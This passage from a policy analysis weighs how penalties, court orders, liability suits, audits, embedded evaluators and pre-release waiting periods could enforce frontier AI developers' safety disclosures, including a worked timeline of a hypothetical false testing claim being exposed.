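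The Great American AI Act would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 2025 bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal would also impose steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

In September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford presented a bipartisan disclosure bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). If the bill treats a breach as a violation of a commission rule, as many federal laws do, each day of a continuing failure would count as a separate violation.

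Even a penalty of $1 million a day would be slow to deter a large developer. A breach worth $200 million, as in the earlier example, would be profitable for the first 222 days.

Daily penalties work well for a missing document or a false statement, because the company can stop them from accumulating by publishing the document or correcting the statement. They work less well when a company releases a model before finishing its tests, because the company can't undo the release and a court might decide that the breach lasted a single day. A company that discovers its own mistake after 200 days may also be tempted to keep quiet because the accumulated penalty is so large, unless the law reduces it for companies that report themselves.

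### Court orders and private suits

A court can order a company to change its conduct long before it decides on a penalty. California sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 for treating their drivers as contractors, and a judge ordered both companies to stop 97 days later. An appeal court suspended the order within two weeks and upheld it in October, but voters made it moot in November by changing the law. An interim order can therefore come within months, but a company with good lawyers may never have to obey it.

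California can't get such an order under SB 53's own enforcement clause, which is one reason its suit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

Private lawsuits don't depend on a regulator's priorities. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, argues that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that the EU's strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026. Under those rules, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses.

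That last rule gives claimants some of the AI Office's power to demand documents, but only after someone has been harmed. The European rules compensate only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not have used them after the July attack. Nobody can bring a product liability claim over a false statement that has injured no one, even if the model is dangerous.

A US House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei, who considers liability insufficient by itself, asking for regulation as well and saying that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer can pay, so the threat of damages can't reflect its full cost.

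### One false statement, caught three ways

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2028 and states in its report that outside testers have finished checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, when they have done only half the work. The day the report is published is day 0. The developer is subject to both California and Illinois law, and no public information contradicts the report.

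How soon anything happens depends on who finds out. The comparison uses these assumptions:

- **Disclosure alone.** A former employee tells a reporter after a year. This is generous, since many false statements would never come out.
- **Annual audit.** The next audit is equally likely to start on any day in the following year. It takes 60 days, and the report appears 30 days later. The auditor checks the claim about testing.
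- **Embedded evaluator.** The evaluator compares the claim with the test records within 14 days. The company then takes 30 days to review the evaluator's text and doesn't redact the finding.
- **After exposure.** The attorney general sues 120 days after the truth becomes public, about as long as California took over the Hugging Face attack. The court imposes a fine two years after that.

| How the truth comes out | Public learns of it | State sues | Court imposes a fine |
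|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone, then a leak | Day 365 | Day 485 | Day 1,215 |
| Annual audit, on average | Day 272 | Day 392 | Day 1,122 |
| Embedded evaluator | Day 44 | Day 164 | Day 894 |

Better checking shortens the wait for public exposure proportionally much more than the wait for the fine. The evaluator exposes the statement 321 days earlier than the leak does, but the fine still takes almost two and a half years because the lawsuit and trial take 850 days in every case. If developers care only about the fine, even an ideal evaluator cuts the wait by only about a quarter.

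Customers gain more. If the developer launches a new model every 73 days, as Anthropic once did, the model is still its newest on day 44, but by day 272 it has launched three more.

The audit report could appear as early as day 90 or as late as day 455, after the leak. The average also depends on how thorough the auditor is. If each audit has only a 50% chance of checking this claim, and later auditors keep looking, the average rises to about day 637. Raising that chance to 80% would lower the average to day 364, and so would auditing every six months with the original 50% chance. Legislators can therefore get the same speed from more thorough audits or more frequent ones.

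The evaluator's result depends most on the assumption about redaction. If the biological test is outside the agreed scope, or the company removes the finding as too sensitive, the public may be no better off than with disclosure alone. The evaluator might also raise the error privately, and the company might correct its report on day 20. Customers would then have a true statement to read from that day on, though nobody would have paid a fine.

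If an employee told the attorney general in the first week, the lawsuit could move up to day 127, but the public might hear nothing until then.

An interim court order could bring consequences sooner. If the evaluator exposed the statement and a court acted as quickly as in the Uber and Lyft case, the developer would have to correct its report and finish the test by day 261, almost two years before the fine. A penalty of $1 million a day until the truth came out would also give the developer a financial reason to welcome the evaluator, because it would owe $44 million after the evaluator's report, compared with about $272 million after the average audit and $365 million after the leak.

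### From disclosure to permission

All these tools leave a developer free to go ahead until somebody objects. At the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law that would sometimes make the developer wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes its main provisions:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
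- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.
- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

When the waiting period ends, the developer can proceed without approval unless the government says no, so this is not quite a licensing system. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would go further by requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit models for government testing before selling them. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would also require testing before deployment (Sen. Warner's office, July 2026). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* says Warner's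 proposals would create the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release.

Under a disclosure rule, the model stays on sale while officials investigate, so the developer gains from every month of delay. If the developer needs approval before selling the model, delay keeps it off the market, which gives the developer a strong reason to hand over its test records quickly.

Amodei's waiting period would do some of this for research. In the worked example, the embedded evaluator's finding appears on day 44 of a 60-day wait, which would leave the government 16 days to decide whether to step in before the model started helping to build its successor. An annual audit would usually come far too late. But the company could still sell the model during the wait, so the wait wouldn't protect customers who relied on the false report.

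Anthropic has said it will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In the example, the evaluator would have just enough time to discover the problem in 14 days, but not enough to publish it.

A waiting period could also fail if developers evaded it. A company might improve its model in many small steps and claim that none was significant. It might also secretly use the new model for research during the wait, which only someone inside the company would see. The rule would therefore depend on embedded evaluators, with all their weaknesses.

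Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. It stresses that its estimates are highly uncertain, and it favours a much longer slowdown.

### Objections to asking first

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a statement in which he says that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

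The cost argument has some merit. In six months, METR raised commitments of about $71 million to fund all its work. Anthropic earned that much about every nine hours in the third quarter, but it is 14% of a year's revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold. Evaluating one developer should cost far less than METR's whole programme, and legislators can exempt start-ups entirely with a revenue threshold, though this also exempts any dangerous models they make.

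Amodei's position on liability is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted the rules mainly to protect itself would have good reason to ask for immunity in return. But Anthropic would still benefit from a law that bound its rivals, as with SB 53. Neither point settles whether the rules would make anyone safer.

The effect of a delay is harder to estimate in dollars. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers very substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 60 to 90 days while its competitors kept going could lose most of its lead, so few will do it unless the law binds their competitors too. An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks the United States has room for some delay, while Lifland thinks that making the risk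 very small would take many years and probably an international agreement.

Legislators might also accept a worse bargain to get a federal law. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the proposal would also involve the federal courts, which could make it harder for officials to block a model arbitrarily.

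Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another federal proposal, which included a three-year limit on state laws about developing AI models. If Congress suspended SB 53 at once and gave its own rules a year to take effect, developers would have a new period without enforceable duties. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. By early December, Congress had not passed any of these proposals.

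The most difficult objection is that test results can be uncertain. Under a disclosure rule, the developer can publish an uncertain result and explain its limits, but an official deciding whether to block a model has to turn the same result into a yes or a no. METR's staff had unusually good access to Anthropic, yet they reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. They also reported that both they and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain, and more access would not have removed that doubt.

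If officials block a safe model, its users lose the benefits and its developer loses sales. If they approve a dangerous one, their approval may give the public more confidence in it than the company's own report would have. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still give the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own models.
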